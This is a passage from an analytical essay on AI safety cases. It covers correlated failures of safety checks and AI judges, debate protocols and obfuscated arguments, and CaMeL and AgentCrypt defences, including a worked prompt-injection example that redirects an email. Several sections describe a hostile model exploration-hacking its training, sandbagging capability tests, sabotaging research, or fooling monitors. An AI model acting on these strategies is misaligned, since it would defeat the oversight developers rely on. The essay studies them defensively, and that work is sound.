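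Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Different people had made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless. They advised against using it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

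Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers and the same specification. They collected 48 acceptable programs, written in three languages by agents running models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the shared failures came from ambiguous or especially hard parts of the specification.

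Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, though, groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures. The improvement was also very uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the others failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more often than an average single program. The average is therefore a poor guide for a developer who has picked one group, because voting may eliminate that group's failures or not reduce them at all, depending on whether its members share a mistake.

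AI models that judge other models' work also make mistakes together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time instead of the 99.99% that independent judges would have achieved. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of judges. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, it is

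$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

With $k = 9$ and $\bar\phi = 0.391$, this gives 2.18. Adding judges of the same kind cannot raise the result above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The same correlation would do a great deal of damage to a pair of safety checks. If two checks each miss 5% of harmful actions, they both miss a given action with probability

$$0.05^2 + 0.391 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 2.1\%,$$

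more than eight times the 0.25% that independence would give. Nobody knows whether real safety checks are as strongly correlated as Kohli's judges. Some of those questions were ambiguous even to people, which may have pushed the models towards the same wrong answers. Still, a developer who multiplies miss rates is assuming a correlation of zero, and that needs evidence.

Using better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. A developer also cannot rely on disagreement between the checks to reveal a shared blind spot, because the checks will agree there. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a partial remedy of looking for contradictions in the models' answers and for signs of shared error in their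 internal activity. Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers, but they cannot reveal a shared error that is consistent with itself.

The direct remedy is to test the checks together and count joint misses. If the checks share a blind spot that covers 1% of cases, 300 random trials will probably reveal it. To support the figure of 0.0125%, a developer would need about 24,000 trials without a joint miss, by the rule of three. Testing cannot feasibly confirm much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could show that separately written programs fail independently at the rates that life-critical systems require. They also found the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

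### Errors at random and errors by choice

A low error rate can mislead when an adversary chooses where the errors fall, just as a blind spot does most damage when the adversary knows where it is. The model in the earlier example gets 0.1% of its million actions wrong, which is 1,000 errors. If those errors were random, they would probably miss all hundred critical actions, but an adversary choosing them could make every critical action fail.

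In general, let a model perform $N$ tasks with an error rate of $\varepsilon$, so that it makes $k = \varepsilon N$ errors, and let $h_1 \ge h_2 \ge \dots \ge h_N$ be the harm that an error on each task would cause, with the most harmful first. Then the expected harm from random errors and the harm from chosen ones are

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i.$$

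If all tasks matter equally, the two sums are equal, and the developer can rely on the error rate. If only a few tasks matter, the second sum can be up to $1/\varepsilon$ times the first, or 1,000 times in that example. The developer would need an error rate below $1/N$ to ensure that a hostile model had not even one error to place. For a million tasks, supporting such a rate would take about three million error-free trials, and a model that recognised the trials could pass them anyway.

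If the developer can tell in advance which tasks matter, it can have people check those and measure the error rate on them separately. UK AISI also mention averaging over many outputs, so that no single response decides anything. Suppose each important decision depends on the majority of 101 outputs. Changing one decision then takes 51 errors, so a thousand errors can change only 19 decisions instead of a thousand. Averaging doesn't help when a single output can do the harm, and UK AISI say that high-stakes uses will need something more robust.

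### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these figures assume that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

A safety case supplies only $P(X \mid A)$, the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts this at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 10% if it were. The reader's overall estimate is

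$$0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.001,$$

or one in a thousand. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so if the developer improved the claimed figure to one in a billion, the reader's estimate would hardly change.

A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They treat this as a lower limit, because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes. These figures don't measure error rates in AI safety cases, but safety cases depend on many more informal judgements than a statistical calculation does.

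The 10% needs a different justification here, because Ord and colleagues were thinking mainly of physical risks such as asteroids and particle accelerators. A mistake in a calculation doesn't make an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth, but a hostile model would look for the mistake. If the reader thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the model is hostile, and expects a hostile model to find and use whatever the argument overlooked, then the risk given a flaw is 10%. The developer can reduce that risk by limiting the damage the model could do if the argument failed. Bringing it down to 1% would reduce the overall risk to about one in ten thousand, which no improvement in the one-in-a-million figure could do.

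One objection is that a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than claimed. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks. But when the claimed risk is one in a million, the risk if the argument is flawed is almost certain to be higher, so allowing for flaws raises the estimate. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt never goes away. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt.

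A second argument can reduce the risk a lot. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed with probability 0.01%, and the overall risk falls from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000. But arguments, like safeguards, can share a flaw. For example, two safety cases for the same model may both rely on one team's capability tests. If half of each argument's 1% chance of being flawed comes from a shared source, both are flawed with a probability of about 0.5%, and the second argument only halves the overall risk, to about one in 2,000.

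## A theorem tested on its assumptions: debate between AI systems

A developer whose safety argument relies on capability tests would gain most from a second argument of a different kind, such as a theorem about how it trained the model. The best-developed candidate is debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about a question before a weaker judge, who rewards the winner. Debate is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, even on questions the judge couldn't answer alone. It is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Because there are theorems about debate, we can check it in the same way as a signature scheme.

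### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose that two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most that was true and useful. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the researchers accept that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

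One of their examples is counting primes. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. Under the rules, she must split her count between the two halves of the range. She says 15 below 50, which is right, and 11 from 50 up, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to split that count too, and they repeat this until, after about seven rounds, she is defending the claim that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge only has to add and to notice that 91 is 7 times 13, without counting any primes.

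The 2018 theorem generalises this. Let $H$ be a judge who can make only quick checks, and $q$ the question. Alice wins with best play if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1,$$

that is, if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge sides with her. With enough rounds, such debates can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. A judge who only checks proposed solutions, without a debate, is limited to the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

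The theorem assumes best play and puts no limit on the players' computing power. Bob beats Alice in the prime game because he knows the true count for each half. For numbers of up to 300 binary digits, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about $2^{150}$ steps. They call the results analogies because they don't expect real AI systems to solve all of PSPACE.

Later work has made the judge's task look even easier, but the difficulty lies with the debaters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the debate, and that the size of this part grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

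### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose a dishonest Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. Exactly one step is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob may be certain that the conclusion is wrong, but if he can challenge only one step, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge sees a step that holds up, just as in an honest argument. Bob would have to challenge 950 steps to have a 95% chance of exposing Alice, which would save the judge little work compared with checking all 1,000.

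Barnes and Christiano described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in *Debate update* (2020), after people had tried out the debate rules on physics questions. They illustrate it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A liar can still claim that it has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't find out which without factoring the number, which is assumed to be infeasible. RSA signatures rely on the same assumption.

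Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to recognise this trick. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they studied, and it looked just like an honest one. They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust roughly those conclusions whose whole proof the debaters could write out and check. The 2018 theorem is still true, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real debater has.

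*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) offers protocols in which the honest player needs only a feasible number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. In return, the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form people could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

### Estimating instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) keeps the short debate but gives Bob an easier job. Alice is now the prover, and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each step is to be true rather than find the flaw.

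1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The protocol works out what these imply for the current claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she named and loses if they differ in the other. Bob's payoff is always the opposite of hers.
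5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats. In the last round a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice presents the 1,000-step argument with one false step. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he gives every step a 99.9% probability of being true, which is consistent with his view that the conclusion is false. Alice can pick any step, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. She therefore can't predict which way his figure is wrong, and on average she gains nothing.

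Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If all 1,000 steps are true and Bob gives each one a probability of 99.9%, Alice can show only that he is off by a tenth of a percentage point on each step, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore works for honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, however the errors are arranged.

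A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true has $\rho = 1{,}000$, because even if each step has only a 0.1% chance of being false, it can be certain that one of them is. A conclusion drawn from many pieces of evidence can have a much lower $\rho$. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the majority decides. Overturning the majority takes 100 faulty studies, a quarter of the 400, so $\rho$ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being faulty, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being overturned, however the faults are correlated.

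The main theorem has two halves. Let $d$ be the depth of the debate and $p$ the share of questions that Alice answers correctly. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her arguments are $\rho$-stable, then by being honest she can expect a payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

on almost every question, against any Bob. And whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob of limited size can hold her average payoff to at most

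$$\frac{p}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small allowance that shrinks as Bob gets larger. The amounts at stake rise by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so when one of Bob's lies comes to light he loses more than it had earned him. A second theorem concerns equilibrium, where Alice commits to her best strategy and Bob to his best reply. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice then answers more than a share $1 - 5\epsilon$ of them correctly, for a chosen $\epsilon$.

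The second half of the main theorem doesn't need stability, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful rather than safe. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praises the technical work but doesn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In her view, it was always possible to defeat such arguments by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was to accept long honest arguments at the same time, and stability rules out any argument where every step has to be right, including ordinary mathematical proofs. For those, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs in Lean and use the debate only for questions that depend on uncertain evidence.

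### How the theorem does on the checks

The theorem covers a very general adversary in one respect, since Bob can defend against any Alice. But it also lets Bob use Alice's abilities throughout his calculation. In practice, both would be copies of the same model or similar ones. Irving accepts, in reply to another comment on the summary, that if Alice were a much stronger or very different model, she could find arguments that Bob can't defend against. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) raises the same objection to debate in general and offers interactive proofs with a single AI system instead. These proofs also have conditions. One version requires that the answer wouldn't change if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, which is related to stability.

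A hostile model might also not try to win the debate. The result about correct answers applies at equilibrium, and training reaches equilibrium only if the model tries the strategies that would get more reward. A model could avoid trying those strategies so that training never reinforces them and its present aims stay intact. Researchers call this exploration hacking. To rule it out, the developer has to assume something about the adversary's strategy, which Goldreich said a security argument should never do.

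The theorem also counts only wrong answers as failures. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can be honest and keep to the task but still disclose, through the transcript, things it shouldn't.

The stability assumption is at least precise. It matches fractional block sensitivity, a quantity mathematicians already study, so people with no stake in AI safety may have their own reasons to work on it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops a further protocol around this quantity. But nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument stable by taking a vote across many pieces of evidence, provided the pieces are independent. The protocol does not check for independence, although safety here also depends on it. For example, it would count ten experiments that rely on the same faulty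 measurement as ten independent pieces of evidence.

A footnote in the corrected version of July 2026 acknowledges an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version. The corrected proof establishes that a good enough Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. It constructs him by a procedure that needs the right answers at every step, and computing those could take exponential time. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, describes this exponential step as probably unavoidable. Bellare's proof for NMAC had a similar weakness, since it used a pair of messages that nobody can find.

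Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a developer monitoring training can tell from Alice's average payoff whether it has succeeded, because a dishonest Alice can't earn as much as an honest one. But this is only true against a good Bob. If training has produced a weak Bob, a high payoff may only mean that he is easy to fool.

An example shows both what the theorem achieves and how loose it is. Suppose a debate has depth 10, with ten subclaims at each level, and $\rho = 2$, which is what a majority vote gives when all ten pieces of evidence agree. In the older kind of debate, a Bob who challenged steps at random might need $10^{10}$ debates to catch a single hidden flaw. In the kind the theorem covers, training gets a usable signal after on the order of $2^{10}$ debates, or about a thousand.

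But suppose the developer wants Alice to be right on 95% of questions, so that $\epsilon$ is 1%. Stability may then fail on at most

$$\frac{0.01}{2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{200{,}000}$$

of the questions. The same limit applies to questions with a subclaim that Alice can't answer. The size of the Bob that the theorem provides is proportional to

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $q$ is now the number of subclaims at each level and $n$ the length of the question. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\eta$ equal to the fraction just calculated, this comes to about $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, each of which may involve running Alice. The whole tree of arguments has only $10^{10}$ endpoints. A far smaller Bob may do just as well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. Its value at this scale is the kind that Damgård saw in loose reductions, as evidence that the design has no basic flaw. It can't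 tell a developer how large a model to train.

### Four claims, and what supports them

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what else a developer would have to establish before relying on such a theorem. It considers a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an isolated data centre and sends out something like a research paper after about 12 hours. The developer then resets everything. The safety case rests on four claims.

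| Claim | What theorems can support | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the models to play the game well | Good enough players exist | Training found them, and the models held nothing back |
| The game rewards correct answers | A short debate gives nearly the same answer as a complete one | A complete debate reaches the truth, and stays right under small errors |
| Behaviour persists in deployment | No direct support | Continued training keeps the error rate low |
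| Being right most of the time is enough | No direct support | A few bad actions can't cause serious harm |

The theorem mainly supports half of the second claim. Buhl and colleagues had to take even that on trust, since the proof was still unpublished when they wrote in May 2025. They leave several boxes for evidence blank, including those for stability and for their belief, which they call mostly a hunch, that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong.

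The only end-to-end attempt to train models this way did not get as far as the first claim. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, had small language models debate multiple-choice questions about long texts, while a stronger commercial model judged the final subclaim. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% and Alice's behaviour barely changed. Larger versions did no better. In a sample debate, Alice's subclaims drifted away from the question and Bob's probabilities remained close to 50%.

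Guan and Hou attribute the result to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way training changes a model, not just to scale. Their experiment can't settle this, because the largest model had 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the debates were shallow. They also trained Bob directly on the right answers to the subclaims, whereas in the theory he learns from the payoffs of the game. They didn't get far enough to test obfuscated arguments. The result is therefore weak evidence against the method, but the first claim still has no experimental support. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should make learning their central concern, because most of their results are about which answers a debate can certify.

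The second claim also requires that a complete debate, with every argument and counterargument written out, would reach the truth. Buhl and colleagues give several reasons it might not. Some good judgements about research come from long experience, and nobody can defend them step by step. A debater could also change the definition of a term between subclaims, and the judge, who sees only the last subclaim, would miss the change. In an older version of debate, the opponent can catch this by cross-examining, but not in prover–estimator debate.

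Human judges may also be wrong in predictable ways. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but the model learns to exploit a consistent bias. Irving gives the example that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which matters because many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research.

People are also too slow to judge every debate, so the sketch uses an AI model trained to imitate them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) casts doubt on that plan. The finding in its title comes from five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Those AI judges weren't trained to imitate particular people, but a developer would still have to show that its own judge responds to arguments as people do.

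Other results are more encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate can help a weaker model decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward. It also cites tests of oversight in four games. Debate did best against a stronger opponent, but every method succeeded less often as the opponent's advantage grew. A measured success rate therefore applies only to the gap in ability at which it was measured.

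For the third claim, the developer keeps running debates about the agent's answers and actions while it is in use, and retrains it on the results. The fourth claim is then largely arithmetic. Suppose a run has 2,000 actions and the error rate is 1%. The agent takes about 20 bad actions, and Buhl and colleagues assume that it takes each one where it does the most damage. The claim holds if sabotaging a paper without detection requires clearly more than 20 bad actions.

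That calculation is valid only if the error rate holds within each run. If 1% is only an average over 100 runs, the agent could behave perfectly in 99 of them and badly in all 2,000 actions of the last. Frequent retraining is supposed to prevent this, so the fourth claim depends on the third. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that both fail where a single bad action could do serious harm, and they conclude that the whole argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was still no documented case of a leading developer using such methods in production.

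### Between testing and full verification

UK AISI, where Buhl and Irving work, still thinks this is the right kind of argument to aim for. Tests on current models may reveal too little about more capable ones, and formally proving that a whole neural network behaves well may be too hard. Asymptotic guarantees fall in between because they combine a proof about an ideal training process with tests of the real one.

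The proof is attractive mainly because it narrows what the experiments have to establish. Instead of showing that a model is honest on questions nobody can check, a developer has to show that the model isn't passing up rewards it could have earned. Buhl and colleagues argue that this is a much better-defined problem, because it doesn't require anyone to say exactly what scheming is. One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her payoff hardly falls, Bob was probably already close to his best reply, and the two are more likely to be at equilibrium. The test could still mislead if Bob is a copy of the same hostile model and is also holding back.

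The approach also partly answers a complaint from Feakins and colleagues that AI developers write safety cases to justify a finished system. Its main evidence is how the developer trains the system, so someone has to plan the argument before training starts.

UK AISI also propose a test for alignment methods in general. A red team gives a model bad aims by any means within a limit on computing. The developer then applies its training method without knowing what the red team did, and the two sides measure how much of the bad behaviour survives. The test has the same weakness as planting errors for a red team to find, since planted aims may be easier to remove than ones that arise by themselves.

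Buhl and colleagues don't expect a guarantee of this kind to be enough for a safety case on its own. They hope that several independent arguments could together make a decent case even if each has flaws. A debate argument and an inability argument look independent, since one rests on a theorem about training and the other on test scores. But a model that deliberately holds back could defeat both, by exploration hacking during training and sandbagging on the tests.

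## Limits enforced outside the model and mathematically certified bounds

A model can't defeat a safety argument by deliberately underperforming if the argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Such an argument can rely on ordinary software that limits what a model's output can cause, or on a theorem that is true of every possible model. Both kinds resemble a security proof more than a red-team exercise does, because they cover every adversary within stated limits.

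### Separating instructions from data

A language model receives its user's request and the text of any email it reads as one stream of words, and nobody knows how to make it reliably obey the request and ignore orders in the email. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, published CaMeL, a design that blocks these attacks, called prompt injections, without requiring the model to recognise them. It builds on a 2023 idea by the software developer Simon Willison, who explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). He suggested using two models. A privileged model has tools, such as the ability to send email, but sees only the user's request. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

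Suppose a user wants to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the steps, and the quarantined model extracts the address and the name. An attacker who has tampered with the notes can't add a step to the plan, but can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The plan then runs as intended and sends the document to the attacker.

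CaMeL adds a check on where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works:

1. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tags and allows or denies the call.

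In Bob's case, the policy might allow email only to trusted addresses. The address came from the notes, which an outsider could have altered, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it. If the interpreter has no bugs, then

$$\text{for every output } o \text{ of the quarantined model},\quad \text{calls}(o) \subseteq \text{plan} \cap \text{policy},$$

where the right-hand side contains the tool calls that are in the plan and that the policies allow. This covers injections nobody has thought of yet.

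CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover harm done through permitted actions. If a user asks for a summary of product reviews, an instruction hidden in one review can still make the quarantined model write a glowing summary. The only action is showing text to the user, which any sensible policy allows. The guarantee also depends on the danger coming from outside the system. A privileged model with harmful aims of its own could write a harmful plan, and only the policies could then block it.

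Somebody also has to write those policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. If the policies are too cautious, users get so many approval requests that they start to approve everything. The interpreter is another weak point. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. It recommends a language designed for security.

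The design makes some tasks harder or impossible. The privileged model must plan without seeing what its tools return, so it can't carry out a request like "do whatever is on today's list". It also needs to know the form of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that two standard benchmarks didn't provide this information, and that CaMeL performed reasonably only after the researchers added it. Findings differ on how much CaMeL still reduces task completion. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected system. In the tests in *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks also rarely succeeded, but with some models CaMeL completed far fewer ordinary tasks than an unprotected system.

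### Encrypting what the model handles

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) protects confidential data and makes much more pessimistic assumptions about the model. Suppose an AI agent has to send a manager, Alice, the salary of an employee called Aron, but fetches Aaron's salary by mistake. The tool that reads the database encrypts every entry before the agent receives it, so that only people entitled to see the entry can decrypt it. Alice can't read the salary she receives, because only Aaron's manager can decrypt it.

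A more advanced version lets the agent calculate with unencrypted data. Software around the agent, which Karthikeyan and colleagues call a wrapper, tracks every entry the agent reads and encrypts the result so that only someone entitled to see all those entries can read it. This stops some indirect leaks. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's, and she requests her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000 and Bob's if he doesn't. She may see either salary, but which one she gets would reveal whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. Because the agent had to read Charlie's salary, the wrapper encrypts the answer so that Alice can't decrypt it.

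The security definition lets the adversary choose the random numbers that determine the model's words, which in effect gives it control of everything the model writes, but the adversary can't alter the wrapper. As in Trevisan's voting example, the definition compares the real system with an ideal one. The adversary must be unable to tell the real system from one whose database returns only permitted entries.

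In 914 test scenarios, the system's agents did the right thing about 84% of the time, and no protected data leaked. In the 338 scenarios with deliberate attacks, the agents were right only about 63% of the time. In 12 scenarios based on two real cases of data theft, they were never right, but the data still stayed private. By the rule of three, 914 tests without a leak would show only that the leak rate is below about one in 300. The stronger claim comes from the design, and the tests mainly check that the programmers implemented it properly.

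The guarantee depends on correct labels. If a label is missing, the system stops with an error, but if someone labels a salary as public, the system will release it. The wrapper can also make exceptions for approved calculations such as averages, and these results can reveal more than intended. If Alice earns 60,000 and learns that the average salary in her team of two is 65,000, she knows that her colleague earns 70,000. The usual remedy is to add random noise to the results, but Karthikeyan and colleagues call this an open problem for conversations with language models.

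The guarantee also covers only confidentiality, so a hostile model could still report an abnormal test result as normal to a doctor who is entitled to see it.

### A theorem about every classifier

Restricting a model from outside does not make its answers more reliable, but a theorem can help against adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that defeated many earlier defences. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no attack below a certain size can succeed against a method called randomized smoothing.

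The method turns any image classifier into a new one. It makes many copies of the image $x$, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, has the original classifier label the copies, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the most common label comes up with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then the new classifier gives the same answer for every image whose distance from $x$ is less than

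$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

Take $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the radius is

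$$R \approx 0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16.$$

An attacker limited to a distance of 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or change a thousand pixels by about 3% of the brightness range each.

The proof finds the worst classifier that is consistent with the measured probabilities. With two labels, this is a classifier whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the probability of the right label under this worst classifier falls to

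$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a move of 1 reduces the right label's share from 99% to about 63%, so that label still wins. The guarantee ends at a move of 1.16, where the share reaches 50%.

The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, which could be a neural network of any size or one designed by an attacker. Unlike the theorem about Full Domain Hash, it needs no hardness assumption, so it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. In practice, nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network. Researchers usually estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input and accept a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong.

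The noise makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 1 was right about 57% of the time, but it was both right and certified to that radius on only 37% of the photographs. For the best classifier at a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. Even a radius of 3 covers few of the changes people would call small. Each photograph contains 150,528 brightness values, so brightening every pixel by 1% of the range, which hardly anyone would notice, moves the image a distance of about 3.9, outside the certified radius.

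### What rounding did to the certificates

The proof treats brightness as a real number, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that exploits this rounding. It takes a single brightness value $x$, subtracts a fixed number $a$, adds $a$ back, and checks whether the result is exactly $x$. The result would always be $x$ in real arithmetic, but on a computer, rounding sometimes changes the last digits. The check passes practically every time if $x$ came from adding noise to $a$, but only about 46% of the time if $x$ came from adding noise to 0.

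The classifier can therefore identify the value to which the noise was added. With $a = 210/255$, or about 0.82, and $\sigma = 0.5$, the standard procedure certifies that the label stays the same within a distance of 1.26. But the value 0, only 0.82 away, gets the other label. The theorem relies on noisy copies of neighbouring images being hard to distinguish, and rounding leaves patterns that distinguish them.

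Voráček and Hein used the same trick to build a classifier with perfect certificates of radius 3 on a thousand test images, although each image has a misclassified neighbour within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use such a classifier to deceive a regulator who knows only the certificates, as carmakers cheated in emissions tests.

They repair this by rounding the noisy image to a coarse grid and drawing the rounded noise directly from random whole numbers, which a computer handles exactly. In the example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct. For small images, the repair added about half a per cent to the computing time. Ordinary classifiers got almost the same certificates before and after the repair, so an honest developer would have lost little by ignoring the problem. But anyone who suspects the model relies on the theorem's guarantee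 for every classifier, and that guarantee did not hold for the version of the procedure that people actually ran.

Rounding can also invalidate certificates for classifiers that were not designed to exploit it. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked simple linear classifiers, which have an exact formula for the safe distance. In about half of their random examples, they found a misclassified point that standard software placed within that distance. When they measured the distance rigorously, they still found such points in about 5% of examples, although the theorem rules them out. They also tested a program that checks neural networks for robustness, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The program wrongly certified 1,531 of the 9,671 images they had attacked.

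Many of these errors were tiny, in one case in the 13th decimal place of the radius. Subtracting a small safety margin is not always enough to correct them, because rounding errors add up, and for some specially chosen numbers the radius was wrong by about a thousand. Jin and colleagues replaced each number in the calculation with an interval certain to contain the true value, and reported the lower end of the final interval as the radius. With this change, their attacks on the random linear classifiers never succeeded.

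### Cryptography against "infinite intelligence"

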